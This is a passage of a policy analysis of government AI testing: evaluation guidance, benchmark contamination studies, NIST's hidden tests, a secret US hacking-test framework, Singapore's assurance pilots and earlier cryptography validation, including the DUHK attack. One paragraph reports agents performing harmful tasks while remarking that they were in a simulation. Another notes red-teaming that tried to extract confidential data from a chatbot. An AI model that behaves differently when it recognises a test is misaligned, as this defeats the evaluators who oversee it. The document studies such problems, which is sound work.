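The network has since dropped the word "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, it has since focused on the science of measurement. Its ten members are now nine countries and the European Union. In July 2026 it published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which gives guidance for outside evaluators.

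Under the guidance, evaluators who compare models should always use the same scoring criteria and graders. They may adapt the prompt to each model if they want to measure the most it can do, because a prompt that suits one model can make another look incapable. They should also check automated judges' scores against human scores on a sample of responses, keep full logs and report how uncertain each score is. Most of this advice addresses problems that arose in the joint exercises.

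Evaluators should also avoid tuning a prompt on the questions used for the final score. The guidance suggests starting with 70–80% of the questions for tuning and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. On a 100-question test, this would leave about 25 questions for scoring, with a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points either way for a model that gets half of them right. The guidance calls this split a rule of thumb, and it is much more sensible for a test with thousands of questions.

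The guidance names Inspect and Moonshot as software that reduces coding errors and makes results easier to reproduce. It also advises most evaluators to start by surveying public tests, and notes that both toolkits come with many of these installed. Evaluators could therefore end up using the same tests as well as the same software.

The network seems aware of the risk of narrowing. In its guidance, it tells evaluators to define what they want to measure before choosing a test, and to acknowledge what they leave out. It also warns that automation creates "selection pressure towards constructs that are readily machine-scoreable". For example, an evaluator can easily automate a test of whether a chatbot gives the right dose of a drug, but not one of whether it detects that a patient is confused. The guidance covers only automated tests, and leaves red teaming and studies of effects on people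 to other documents.

It also doesn't establish which steps evaluators should prioritize if they can't do them all. This is probably the most important question for baseline quality, because the weakest testers are the least likely to complete every step.

### Public questions and fresh ones

A model can score well on a public test because it is capable or because its training data included the questions. To tell these apart, researchers write new questions of the same kind and compare the scores. They also need to test a model that was trained on neither set, because the new questions may be harder.

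*CoEval* (2026) trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to memorise 200 public science questions, then tested it on those questions and on 100 fresh ones. It ran the same tests on the same model without this training and on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

| Model | Public questions | Fresh questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model before memorising | 62.5% | 53% | 9.5 points |
| Small model after memorising | 100% | 74% | 26 points |
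| GPT-4o mini | 84.5% | 81% | 3.5 points |

After memorising the public questions, the small model beat GPT-4o mini on them but still did worse on the fresh ones. It scored 26 points higher on the public questions than on the fresh ones, but this gap was already 9.5 points before it memorised anything, so memorising added about 16 points. If its original training had already included some of the public questions, the true effect of memorising would be larger.

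The training also raised the small model's score on fresh questions by 21 points. The model may have learned some science or only become better at this style of question, and scores on fresh questions in the same format don't show which. Such questions are a good check for memorised answers but a weaker one for teaching to the test, since a developer can train a model on thousands of similar questions without using the real ones.

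*CoEval*'s 16-point figure comes from an extreme case, so it is not an estimate for commercial models. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) is more relevant to them. It tested 47 publicly released models on original questions, reworded versions and new, unpublished equivalents. Contamination raised scores, but mostly by similar amounts across models, so it rarely changed their order.

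*GIM* (2026) likewise found that 47 model configurations ranked almost the same on public and private questions, with a correlation of about 0.97. This is more reassuring about the rankings than about the scores. *GIM* reports estimates of ability, and such estimates usually adjust for how hard the questions proved to be. If every model had memorised some of the public questions, those questions would have looked easier, and the adjustment could have hidden the effect. The public questions may also have been too new for many models to have trained on them.

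Rewording a question also doesn't always remove the advantage of having seen it. *CleanScore* (2026) compares a model's accuracy on a question's public wording with its accuracy on independently written versions that need the same answer. The researchers checked the method on four models they had deliberately trained on the public wording of 100 questions. They caution that finding no gap mostly rules out a benefit from the exact wording. A model that had learned the answer itself could do equally well on every version.

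Whether uniform inflation matters depends on how people use the score. Suppose two chatbots would refuse 70% and 75% of new harmful requests, but training on the public test adds ten points to both scores. A customer who compares them will still choose the better one. But if the pass mark is 80%, both will pass when neither should. Public tests are therefore safer for comparing products than for certifying them. In a test of dangerous capabilities, contamination would instead make a model look more dangerous than it is.

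Models can also recognise that they are being tested without having seen the questions. In the third joint exercise, agents sometimes carried out a harmful task while remarking that it was a simulation. In 156 English tasks per model, the testers noticed at least two such cases for one model and five for the other. Unrealistic tools explained many of these cases but not all. The counts include only cases where the model mentioned the simulation, and the network's guidance warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. A widely used toolkit could make tests easier to recognise if they all have a similar style, but none of these experiments measured that.

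### Keeping the questions back

The obvious remedy for contamination is to hide the test questions, which NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* does by running the tests itself. Organisations can submit unpublished data along with a task, and developers can submit models. NIST runs the models on the data and publishes the results. It protects the submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, the American government's label for material that is sensitive but not classified.

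The programme launched in July with three tests and results from a single model, and NIST hopes to have hundreds of tests eventually (NIST, 2026). The first three involve analysing images from quantum science, genomics and public safety, and have little to do with the harms that most AI toolkits test for. NIST also warns that a model's results on these tasks may not carry over to new ones.

AITE's main advantage over an open toolkit is that a model can't score well by memorising the questions, as long as the data stays secret. NIST also applies the same metrics to every model, publishes the uncertainty in each score and has no product to sell. A firm that tests its own models with Inspect can choose the settings and decide not to publish bad results.

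Secrecy doesn't prevent every kind of gaming. Suppose a hidden test has 400 questions, and a developer submits 20 versions of a model that are all equally good and would each get about half of them right. If chance affects each version separately, the best will score nearly five percentage points above its true ability. A tester can prevent this by enforcing a limit on how often each developer submits a model.

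Hidden tests are also harder to correct. Users of Inspect Evals can report bugs because they can read the code. If one of AITE's hidden questions had the wrong answer recorded, only NIST and the organisation that provided the data could easily find out. Developers would see a low score and might reasonably blame their own model.

For firms that barely test, AITE is probably less useful than a toolkit. A small company can run a toolkit every time it changes its product and fix any problems before anyone else knows about them. With AITE, it has to wait in a queue, and its result then appears on a public leaderboard next to those of much larger companies. Firms with weak products therefore have little reason to volunteer.

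### The undisclosed American framework

In June 2026, President Trump told officials to write tests of how well the most advanced American models can hack. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that they had settled the details by 3 August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI had broken into other companies' systems. The White House went further than hiding the questions, as it did not immediately say which metrics it would use or how it would report results.

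Masnick (2026), in *Trump's AI Framework Is So Bad They Won't Show You What's In It*, quotes reports that the White House doesn't plan to publish the framework. Developers can choose to submit a new model up to 30 days before its release. Officials gave an overview to staff from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Masnick, a harsh critic of the plan, objects that the rest of the industry had to guess.

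Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, has sued for the documents (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* quotes its complaint about a "secret de facto regulatory regime". The worry is that developers may feel unable to refuse a review that is voluntary in name. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports a further allegation that secrecy could hide corruption. These are opponents' claims in a lawsuit, and nobody outside the process has enough information to confirm or dismiss them.

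The government released 132 pages in September, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed very little. On 30 October it withheld another 30 records in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists among them a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government withheld the records despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

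Detailed hacking tests could help attackers, and developers could tune their models to them, so there are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. These reasons apply much less to the legal basis for the review, the terms for taking part or the meaning of a bad result. In Lazear's model, drivers know the speed limit, and hiding where the police are watching can make them slow down everywhere.

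| | Open toolkit | AITE | US framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Public | Hidden | Undisclosed |
| Metrics | Public | Public | Undisclosed |
| Who runs the test | Anyone | NIST | Federal government |
| Results | The user decides whether to publish | Public, with the model's name | No public reporting rules |
| Risk of contamination | High | Low | Probably low |
| Who can find errors in the test | Any user | NIST and the data's provider | Officials, and perhaps the developers taking part |

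The American framework might still be a better test of hacking than anything in an open toolkit. Its designers may have classified knowledge of real attacks, and a developer can't easily train for questions it has never seen. But outsiders can't check whether the tests are any good, and a company that wasn't at the White House meeting can't copy them to improve its own testing.

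## Pilots and interviews with firms

Firms have tried Singapore's official testing methods in two programmes and published some of what they learned. Banks and insurers in the Veritas trials mostly assessed invented systems. Firms in the Global AI Assurance Pilot of 2025 tested real products, but largely with commercial testers' own software. Researchers' interviews elsewhere with people who build or audit AI systems give a less favourable picture of testing tools.

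### The Veritas trials

Veritas began as a written method, and the software came later. The Gradient Institute wrote the first version in 2020 with HSBC, UOB and several other firms. McCalman, who worked at the institute, describes it in *Assessing AI fairness in finance* (2021). The people responsible for an AI system answer 18 questions about it. An independent assessor then judges how well the system follows the Singapore regulator's fairness principles.

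The system's owners choose the fairness measure themselves. They have to state what they consider fair, explain how they will measure it and provide evidence that the system achieves it. McCalman compares this choice to fair hiring, where some people favour gender quotas and others favour hiding applicants' gender from recruiters. This freedom makes banks less likely to all use the same metric. But a bank could pick a measure that its system already satisfies, and outsiders can object only if the bank publishes its choice.

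In one trial, the method led a team that included HSBC to look for a harm that a simpler check would have missed. The team assessed a system for marketing personal loans. A simple check would compare how often the system contacts people in different groups, but a system that contacts every group equally often could still push one of them into debt. The team also measured how much the marketing raised the default rate compared with customers who had come to the bank on their own, both overall and for groups at particular risk.

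The loan system was synthetic because a full assessment of a real one would have revealed the bank's priorities and its customers' data. Banks in the team assessed similar systems internally to keep the examples realistic, but those assessments stayed private. According to CNPLaw's *Fairness principles for artificial intelligence and data analytics* (2021), a law firm's note on the method, it was not yet clear how the principles would work outside simulations.

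The next round had the same limitation. In Swiss Re's *A journey into Responsible AI*, the reinsurer and the consultancy Accenture imagined a life insurer that uses a model to pick existing customers for a simplified application. The insurer wanted the model's false negative rate, the share of eligible customers it wrongly leaves out, to differ by no more than 20% between groups. The result for ethnicity was satisfactory, but the model wrongly left out too many men. The insurer then set different cut-off scores for men and women, which brought the difference within the limit.

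Swiss Re took the 20% threshold from the four-fifths rule, an American hiring guideline also used in AI Verify. The rule works poorly on error rates. A model fails if it wrongly leaves out 1% of eligible women and 1.5% of eligible men, a difference of half a percentage point, but passes if it leaves out 40% of the women and 47% of the men, a difference of seven points. Veritas lets each firm set its own threshold, but firms that copied this published example would all use 20%.

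Other consortium members applied Veritas methods to credit scoring, marketing and insurance fraud, according to the regulator's announcement, republished by Mondo Visione (2022). By June 2023, seven institutions, including DBS, HSBC and Standard Chartered, had tried to fit the method into their own governance. A later announcement, also on Mondo Visione, lists their main lessons as using a consistent framework across countries, matching scrutiny to risk and training staff. These lessons, though sensible, don't include any fault that a bank found or any test that it added. Matching scrutiny to risk had been part of the method from the start, because McCalman's team thought full assessments of hundreds of small models might be impossible.

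Development of the Veritas code continued after version 2.0 in 2023. AI Verify Foundation's *Veritas, AI Verify, and Beyond* reports that a combined version of the Veritas and AI Verify toolkits was launched at an event held after the 2025 pilot had begun. It took under two minutes to set up instead of 15, but had not yet been released to the public.

The regulator has meanwhile endorsed a broader product, the MindForge AI Risk Management Toolkit, which also covers generative AI and agents. A consortium of 24 firms developed the toolkit, which FF News describes as containing a handbook and a collection of case studies. Veritas's role in it is unclear, but the regulator may now influence banks' testing more through written advice than through software.

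### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

In February 2025, the AI Verify Foundation and its parent, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), began pairing organisations that used generative AI with specialist testing firms. The foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) covers 17 organisations and 16 testers, about half of them based in Singapore. The products included Changi Airport's chatbot, a hospital's tool for summarising medical reports and a bank's assistant for drafting emails to wealthy clients. Nine were in full use, seven were in beta or open to selected users, and one was still in testing.

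Ten testers in the pilot used their own proprietary platforms, and the rest used purpose-written scripts and their existing test libraries, so the pilot was not mainly a trial of Project Moonshot. The organisers wanted to learn what Moonshot should include in future. The pilot is therefore better evidence of what firms need from a toolkit than of a toolkit's effects.

Each organisation first decided which risks mattered most. Inaccuracy was the most common, cited in 15 of the 17 cases, followed by harmful content and breaches of rules specific to the product's use, each cited in nine. Five cases cited unfair bias and three cited security. The pairs then chose a subset to test in the time available, so some high-priority risks went untested. A deadline, like an official test, can evidently lead firms to narrow their testing.

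Most pairs combined several kinds of test:

| Kind of test | Cases out of 17 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation of unusual situations | 10 | Resaro added errors and missing values to 100 ordinary queries for an anti-money-laundering assistant |
| Data made for the product | 9 | Verify AI had a language model write questions from the document behind a road safety chatbot |
| Red teaming | 7 | Vulcan tried to make a manufacturer's internal chatbot reveal confidential information |
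| Standard benchmarks | 5 | Parasoft checked code that an AI assistant had rewritten against its standard security rules |

A public test library mainly supplies ready-made benchmarks, but only five pairs used any. They used them to test for general risks such as toxic content, but not to check whether a product answered accurately from its owner's internal documents, because no public benchmark could contain the right questions. If these firms are typical, a company that ran only ready-made tests would miss much of what could go wrong with its product.

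The pairs struggled most with test data, which 13 of the 17 called a major difficulty. Five had trouble with access to the product or its speed, and five with confidentiality. Many pairs spent a total of 50–100 hours on the work. The combined Veritas and AI Verify toolkit saves 13 minutes on installation, which is trivial by comparison. Testing a credit model differs from testing a chatbot, but public bodies could probably improve baseline quality more by helping firms make test data than by making software easier to install.

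### What outside testers added

The clearest example of an added check comes from Changi General Hospital, whose product extracts facts from medical reports and recommends how doctors should monitor each patient. SoftServe, which tested the product, added two checks to the obvious one of comparing the final summary and recommendation with a doctor's. It compared the extracted facts with a list that a person had verified, and it put those facts through the decision tree in the medical guidelines to see what recommendation should follow.

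These extra tests help locate a fault. Suppose a patient had five polyps and the product recommended a check-up too late. If the product had recorded only three polyps, the first extra test would show that it had misread the report. If it had recorded five, the second would show that it had applied the guidelines wrongly. Both tests ran as ordinary code, so the hospital relied less on a language model to grade the answers.

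At Changi Airport, one tester tried to provoke harmful content while another also looked for harmless questions that the chatbot refused to answer. A firm that ran only the first kind of test could improve its score by making the chatbot refuse almost everything. In both cases, however, the extra checks came from specialists who had studied the product, and a free download doesn't provide that help.

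Most testers used only a few hundred test cases, which is too few to find rare faults reliably. A set of 300 randomly chosen cases has a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects one in 100 uses, but only a 26% chance if the fault affects one in 1,000. In an essay that the foundation published with its findings, the co-founder of Guardrails AI, one of the testers, estimates that catching a 0.01% failure with 99.99% confidence takes approximately 10,000 prompts. That estimate is far too low, because 10,000 random prompts have about a 63% chance of catching the failure, and reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000. The corrected figure strengthens his argument that testers should deliberately simulate unusual situations instead of relying on random ones.

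Thirteen or 14 of the pairs used a language model as a judge (the foundation gives both figures), and about as many used human reviewers. PwC, which tested products for two banks, advised having experts check a sample of the judge's decisions. In Singapore's later joint tests with other governments, automated judges were often more lenient than people, which suggests that PwC's advice was good.

The organisers did not ask for the test results. This presumably made firms more willing to take part, but nobody can add up how many faults the testers found or how many the firms fixed. The foundation also doesn't report what each firm had tested beforehand, so even the hospital's case can't be compared with what it would have done by itself. Many participants were large banks, hospitals and technology companies that had volunteered, and the testers had a commercial reason to show that outside testing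 was worthwhile.

### From the pilot to official guidance

AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* collects suggestions from participants, who asked for more uniformity. Some wanted tests that would give the same result whichever firm ran them, and others wanted accreditation for testers. These requests came partly from testing companies, which would benefit if customers trusted accredited testers more. But customers also have good reason to want comparable results, since they otherwise can't tell whether one product is safer than another or just had an easier test. PRISM Eval, which tested the airport's chatbot, complained about the cost and complexity of testing for organisations without large security budgets or expertise in language models.

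IMDA used the pilot's lessons in its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines. The kit also draws on feedback from more than 60 companies and advice from two government agencies, so it is hard to attribute any one recommendation to the pilot. Still, some of its advice closely resembles the pilot's, such as testing a product's components as well as its final answers. The consultation draft covered four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. Version 1.0 added bias in decision-making, which had been a concern in five of the pilot's cases.

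The kit has no common pass mark. IMDA concludes that one baseline couldn't apply to every product, because a medical diagnosis tool needs to be more accurate than a general enquiry service. Each organisation therefore sets its own threshold before testing. This avoids the main danger of a common threshold, but the weakest testers may struggle to make decisions without one, as practitioners in Japan did.

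Some uniformity may come instead from the kit's "core benchmarks", public tests that IMDA recommends for common situations. IMDA listed ten in January 2026, two of which were already available in Moonshot. It was still developing five others, on subjects such as Singapore's law and content that would be illegal or harmful in South East Asia. Small firms that want to know whether their chatbots understand Singapore's law will probably run the same official test. But IMDA recommends no core benchmark for bias or data leakage, because what counts as a fair decision or a secret depends too much on the product.

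The kit's influence has since spread beyond Singapore's firms. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* adapts the kit's process for evaluators in general and warns that standard benchmarks rarely cover everything that matters in a finished product. If other countries adopt this process, their evaluators will start with the same steps but could still choose very different tests.

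### The permanent programme

The pilot became a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026*. That total probably includes the pilot's 17, because the latest group had 13. Three of the 13 deployers had also taken part in the pilot: Changi General Hospital, the technology company NCS and the software firm Fourtitude. Each returned with a different tester. They presumably found the first round useful, but firms that return for more testing are not a good guide to baseline quality.

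The entry rules make the sample even less representative. OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) notes that an application must add something new to the organisers' knowledge. This makes sense for a programme meant to improve guidance, but it could exclude an ordinary customer service chatbot, the kind of product many inexperienced firms release, if similar ones have already been tested. Participants get no regulatory approval, so they have less reason to treat the tests as an exam.

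The permanent programme also gives firms more direction than the pilot did. AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* tells applicants to begin with the Starter Kit when deciding what to test, then consider risks specific to their product. At least one participant did both. According to the AI Verify Foundation, the testers of a customer service chatbot covered the four risks in the original kit and added religious, racial, political and royal sensitivities.

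Participants have to publish a case study, so researchers could examine this more systematically by comparing the risks that the pilot's firms chose with those chosen by firms that began with the kit. If the later firms all tested the kit's risks and few others, that would suggest the kit had narrowed what firms test. If they also tested risks of their own, the kit would have added checks. This evidence would be weak because the two groups' products differ, but it would be better than anything available now.

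Shared blind spots could also come from the testers. Three companies, AIDX, Knovel Engineering and Vulcan, tested eight of the latest 13 applications. If each company reuses its platform for different customers, a fault in one platform could affect several products, even if none of those products used a government toolkit. An accreditation programme that Singapore announced in May 2026 might catch some of these faults, or it might push all the testers towards the same methods. Some convergence is intended, since the programme is meant to "codify what good AI testing looks like".

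### The American insurance questionnaire

Insurance regulators in a dozen American states agreed to pilot the AI Systems Evaluation Tool in 2026. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners developed the tool, which collects information through forms rather than running tests. Insurers report how much they use AI, how they govern it, which systems carry high risk and what data those systems use. While regulators were drafting the tool, insurers' trade groups worried about the workload and the confidentiality of the answers. Consumer advocates have long wanted regulators to test the outcomes of insurers' models as well as review their governance.

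An insurer could complete every form without running any new tests, but one that has to describe its tests for unfair discrimination might run some so that it has something to report. The pilot could therefore affect baseline quality without providing any code. It could also give regulators a record of what firms test, including firms that would never volunteer for a trial. Makers of voluntary toolkits lack such a record. If regulators asked the same questions again after a toolkit came out, they could see which insurers had added or dropped tests.

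### Interviews with auditors

*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest interview study of testing tools. It draws on 27 interviews with 35 people who audit AI systems or build tools for audits, at technology companies, government agencies, universities, newsrooms and nonprofits. It also classifies 390 tools by purpose, but these include checklists and statements of principle, so only some are toolkits in the sense of software for running tests.

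About 120 of the tools measured a system's performance and more than 180 helped auditors set or manage standards, but only about 45 helped them discover harms and two helped them communicate results. This imbalance could narrow what auditors evaluate, because an auditor who looks for free software will mostly find programs that measure known problems. But a count of tools doesn't show what auditors do with them. Some ways of discovering harm, such as talking to the people a system affects, may also need software less than calculating a fairness metric does.

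In the interviews, experienced auditors often adapted existing tools or built their own, which suggests that they don't simply accept what a tool computes. Some found checklists and assessment templates too focused on fairness, and one auditor at a civil society group wanted guidance on everything else. Another described having to find and combine open-source tools, which requires "expertise to know what to look for". Unlike these auditors, a firm doing its first test may not know that a toolkit is incomplete.

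For such firms, the interviews also support the argument that toolkits raise baseline quality. A researcher at a large technology company told Ojewale and colleagues that many organisations did not know where to start. The researcher did not think a checklist or template was the right answer, but thought a tool with a built-in framework helped. Auditors in general wanted standards that were more consistent and better suited to particular uses. These wishes conflict to some extent, and the Starter Kit handles this by standardising the steps of testing while leaving many of the tests to the firm.

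An earlier survey that Ojewale and colleagues cite supports a similar conclusion. Of 152 audit practitioners, 62% used existing tools such as AI Fairness 360, but only 7% followed a standard framework for the whole audit. Practitioners were therefore much more likely to share software than a complete method. If they chose different questions and used the same software only to calculate the answers, only the harness and the metrics would be homogenized.

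Ojewale and colleagues found their interviewees through professional contacts and referrals, and 22 of the interviews were in North America and the other five in Europe. Many interviewees were outside auditors, whose biggest problem was often that companies would not give them data. This finding applies poorly to toolkits like AI Verify, because a firm that tests its own product has less trouble getting data. The interviewees' preference for adapting tools is more applicable, since users of Inspect also adapt tools.

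Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, tested an assessment method on a large company's tool for labelling business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating help with housing. The method covers much more than measurement. An outside assessor interviews everyone from managers to the people a system affects, then rates each stage of development against a table of good practices. The researchers also interviewed six experts about the method.

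Kim and colleagues found early evidence that the method was usable in both organisations and could identify problems specific to each system. A test library, by contrast, can find only the problems its developers thought of. However, the people who designed the method also ran both trials, without a comparison group. Kim and colleagues call for larger and longer studies, and acknowledge that one-off audits might find similar problems.

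### Watching developers use fairness toolkits

Two other studies looked more closely at the software itself. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (Deng and colleagues, 2022) had practitioners think aloud as they worked with toolkits, then used an online survey to check how widely the findings applied. The toolkits were AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, as Ojewale and colleagues note. Practitioners needed more help adapting them to their own products and discussing the results with colleagues. AI Verify and Veritas both drew on these libraries, so the findings probably apply to Singapore's toolkits better than most research on companies' tools does.

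Findings about fairness toolkits apply less well to Inspect. A fairness toolkit produces a number that users have to interpret as a moral judgment, whereas many of Inspect's tests measure whether a model can complete a task. Inspect's users are also often professional evaluators. The closest equivalent to a confused Fairlearn user may be a small company that runs a ready-made test in Moonshot and doesn't know whether 80% is a good score.

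Balayn and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, came closest to asking whether a toolkit adds checks or replaces them. They asked 30 practitioners to develop a machine-learning model, then analysed the practices that the practitioners reported. They concluded that toolkits could have good and bad effects, and that practitioners' backgrounds and organisations strongly influenced how they used the toolkits. A short exercise can't show what a firm would do over several years, and practitioners may describe their work as more careful than it is.

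Still, this result fits the economic theory better than a clear finding for or against toolkits would. A developer who has never considered fairness might learn from a toolkit that error rates can differ between groups. Another, whose manager wants a completed report by Friday, might calculate only the metrics on the screen. If organisations matter as much as Balayn and colleagues suggest, the same government toolkit could improve testing at one developer's firm but not at the other's.

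## Earlier government test suites for compilers, encryption and bug-finding tools

Governments supplied tests for other people's software decades before they released AI toolkits. American public bodies wrote tests for encryption, compilers (programs that translate source code into instructions a computer can run) and tools that search code for bugs. Of the three, encryption has by far the best records of what testing found and missed.

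| | Encryption | Compilers | Bug-finding tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government supplied | Test inputs with known answers, and requirements for finished modules | Programs that a correct compiler must run properly or reject | Small programs with deliberate flaws |
| Who had to use it | Vendors selling to federal agencies | Vendors selling to federal agencies or the military | Nobody |
| Who ran the tests | Accredited laboratories and, more recently, vendors | Vendors, then official testers | Anyone |

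### How the encryption tests work

American federal agencies must protect sensitive but unclassified data with officially validated cryptographic modules. A module is the part of a product that does the encryption, such as a chip or a software library, and hundreds of products can contain the same one. NIST and a Canadian security agency run the validation programme, which began in 1995. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* reports more than 5,000 validated modules, of which over 1,000 are still active.

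The programme first checks whether each algorithm gives the right answers. Mouha and Celi (2020) explain in *Extending NIST's CAVP Testing of Cryptographic Hash Function Implementations* how this works for hash functions, which turn a message of any length into a short code called a hash. For example, a correct implementation of the standard function SHA-256 always turns the letters "abc" into a hash that begins with ba7816bf.

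NIST sends the product messages of different lengths and checks the hashes that come back. In another test, the product starts with a random message and builds each new message from the three previous hashes. It does this 1,000 times and repeats the process 100 times, producing 100,000 hashes. One mistake almost certainly changes every hash after it. If a bug affected one random message in 10,000, the test would have a 99.995% chance of exposing it.

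Tests of this kind go back to 1977, when officials wrote one for an earlier encryption standard. They used new questions "to verify that the device has not been designed just to pass" the fixed ones. This was easy because a computer can work out the right answer to any new question.

A product with correct algorithms can still leak its secret keys or choose them badly. According to NIST, an accredited laboratory therefore tests the whole module against a longer list of requirements, and the two governments review the results before issuing a certificate.

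Since 2019, NIST has been moving the algorithm tests from the laboratories to its own servers. Vendors can run these tests themselves and practise on a demonstration server before the official attempt. These tests are fairly similar to an AI toolkit, except that NIST generates the questions and checks the answers. The module tests are much less similar, because they involve a paid laboratory, a government review and a certificate that vendors need for federal sales.

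### Flaws found during testing

NIST's counts of flaws in the products vendors submitted are the best evidence from these cases that official tests can raise baseline quality. The 2002 figures below come from a talk by the programme's director, reported in Route Fifty's *FIPS testing finds lots of mistakes in crypto IT* (2002). The 2011 figures come from two NIST handouts, *ITL's Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)* and *ITL's Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program (CAVP)*.

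| Share with security flaws | 2002 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Modules | 80 of 164 (49%) | 61% |
| Algorithms | 88 of 332 (27%) | 8% |

The flaws found in cryptographic modules in 2002 involved physical security, random numbers or key handling. According to the 2011 handouts, vendors corrected them during testing. NIST concluded that without the testing programme, the government would have had less than a 50% chance of buying correctly implemented cryptography.

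NIST's conclusion assumes that vendors would otherwise have sold the same code unchanged. Some vendors probably submitted unfinished work because they knew a laboratory would check it, and would have tested it more carefully without one. But even if only a third of the flawed modules in 2011 would have reached customers, they would still have made up about one in five of all modules submitted.

If developers had started checking their code against the official answers before submitting it, that would explain the fall in algorithm flaws. Such checking is mostly good for a hash function, because the easiest way to get thousands of random hashes right is to write the function correctly, but in an AI test it might be a worrying sign of teaching to the test. The two years may not be comparable, however, because many of the later algorithms may have been small revisions of ones that had already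 passed.

These figures cover only vendors that submitted products for testing, and most did so because federal agencies couldn't buy their products otherwise. Organizations that test their AI poorly have no such reason to use a voluntary toolkit.

### The DUHK attack

Cohney, Green and Heninger (2018) developed the DUHK ("Don't Use Hard-coded Keys") attack in *Practical state recovery attacks against legacy RNG implementations*. It targets X9.31, a method of generating random numbers that American standards approved until 2016. Encryption products use random numbers to create secret keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can read the encrypted messages.

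X9.31 uses a secret key K, a seed V that changes at every step, and the current time T. If E means encryption with K, and ⊕ combines two strings of bits in a way that is easy to undo, each step is:

I = E(T)

R = E(I ⊕ V)

V′ = E(R ⊕ I)

The product uses R as its random number and V′ as the seed for the next step. An attacker who knows K and sees R can guess the time, calculate I, and reverse the encryption to find V. The attacker can check the guess against a second random number from the same product, then work out later numbers, including those the product uses to make its secret keys.

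The generator's security therefore depends on keeping K secret. Researchers pointed this out in 1998, but NIST's description of the method never specified how to generate K. Fortinet, which makes firewalls and equipment for private networks, used an example key from NIST's test material as K throughout version 4 of its operating system. Cohney and colleagues could work out the generator's state in under a second and found more than 25,000 vulnerable devices on the internet.

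A known-answer test can't detect this fault. The tester chooses K, V and T and checks R, so the product passes if its arithmetic is right, whatever key it uses after the test. The numbers it generates also look random to anyone who doesn't know K. A Fortinet programmer probably copied the example key from the test documents, and if so, the public test contributed to the fault.

The laboratories had a better chance of noticing, because vendors had to describe how they handled keys. Cohney and colleagues read the descriptions from 288 vendors with X9.31 certificates. Twelve vendors described a fixed key, 149 described a safe method and 127 didn't mention the key.

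The true number of vendors with this fault could be higher or lower than twelve. Cohney and colleagues could examine the software of only one of the twelve, Fortinet. Another, BeCrypt, told them that the fixed key in its module was only for self-tests. But Fortinet described its key only as "generated external to the module", which gave little hint of how serious the problem was. Some of the 127 silent vendors may have had the same fault.

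NIST told the researchers that the laboratories had conflicts of interest because vendors pay them, and that the skill and workload of laboratory staff were also problems. Green (2017), in *Attack of the week*, went further, calling government certifications of cryptography "largely worthless". Commenters objected that certification at least stops vendors from selling ciphers they invented themselves. NIST's counts of corrected flaws also suggest that Green went too far. A certificate was good evidence that a product calculated correctly, but much weaker evidence that it was secure.

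The programme was also slow to drop X9.31, an outdated method of generating random numbers. A better family of generators was available from 2006, yet X9.31 accounted for 47% of the relevant certificates issued from 2008 to 2016. Vendors had little reason to pay for a change while the old method still earned a certificate.

### Test modes and untested inputs

Preparing software for a test can introduce a fault. In 2007, a user found that the validated version of OpenSSL, a free encryption library, was producing predictable random numbers. A coding mistake in a required self-test had left the generator using its test seed. The ordinary version, which didn't need the self-test, was unaffected.

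Duchovni (2007), in *Flaws in OpenSSL FIPS Object Module*, argued that such mistakes were to be expected. Random numbers can't be checked against a correct answer, so developers had to add a predictable mode for the tests, and the tests examined only that mode. In 2013, researchers found a more extreme case in OpenSSL's validated library, where another generator had passed validation even though it crashed or stalled whenever a program tried to use it.

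The tests also missed bugs triggered by inputs that nobody had thought to include. Mouha and Celi found that 11 of the 12 hash functions in Apple's encryption library looped endlessly on messages of about four gigabytes or longer. Apple used the library in iPhones and Macs, and it was part of 20 validated modules. NIST's longest test message was 65,535 bits, or about eight kilobytes, and NIST described such lengths in its documentation as adequate for finding errors.

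A public competition to choose a new hash function had used a much longer test message, of one gigabyte, but that would still have been too short to trigger Apple's bug. Mouha and Celi designed a new test for very large messages. Because there was one official suite, they could add the test for every vendor at once. But NIST's earlier tests had missed the bug in all 20 modules, and someone found it only by looking beyond those tests.

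### Vulnerabilities in certified products

*sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) tried to measure how often certified products turn out to be insecure, which individual scandals can't show. It studied Common Criteria, an international scheme that certifies many kinds of security product. The scheme differs from NIST's programme but also relies on accredited laboratories and published requirements. The researchers used software to match 5,356 certificates with the US government's database of known vulnerabilities.

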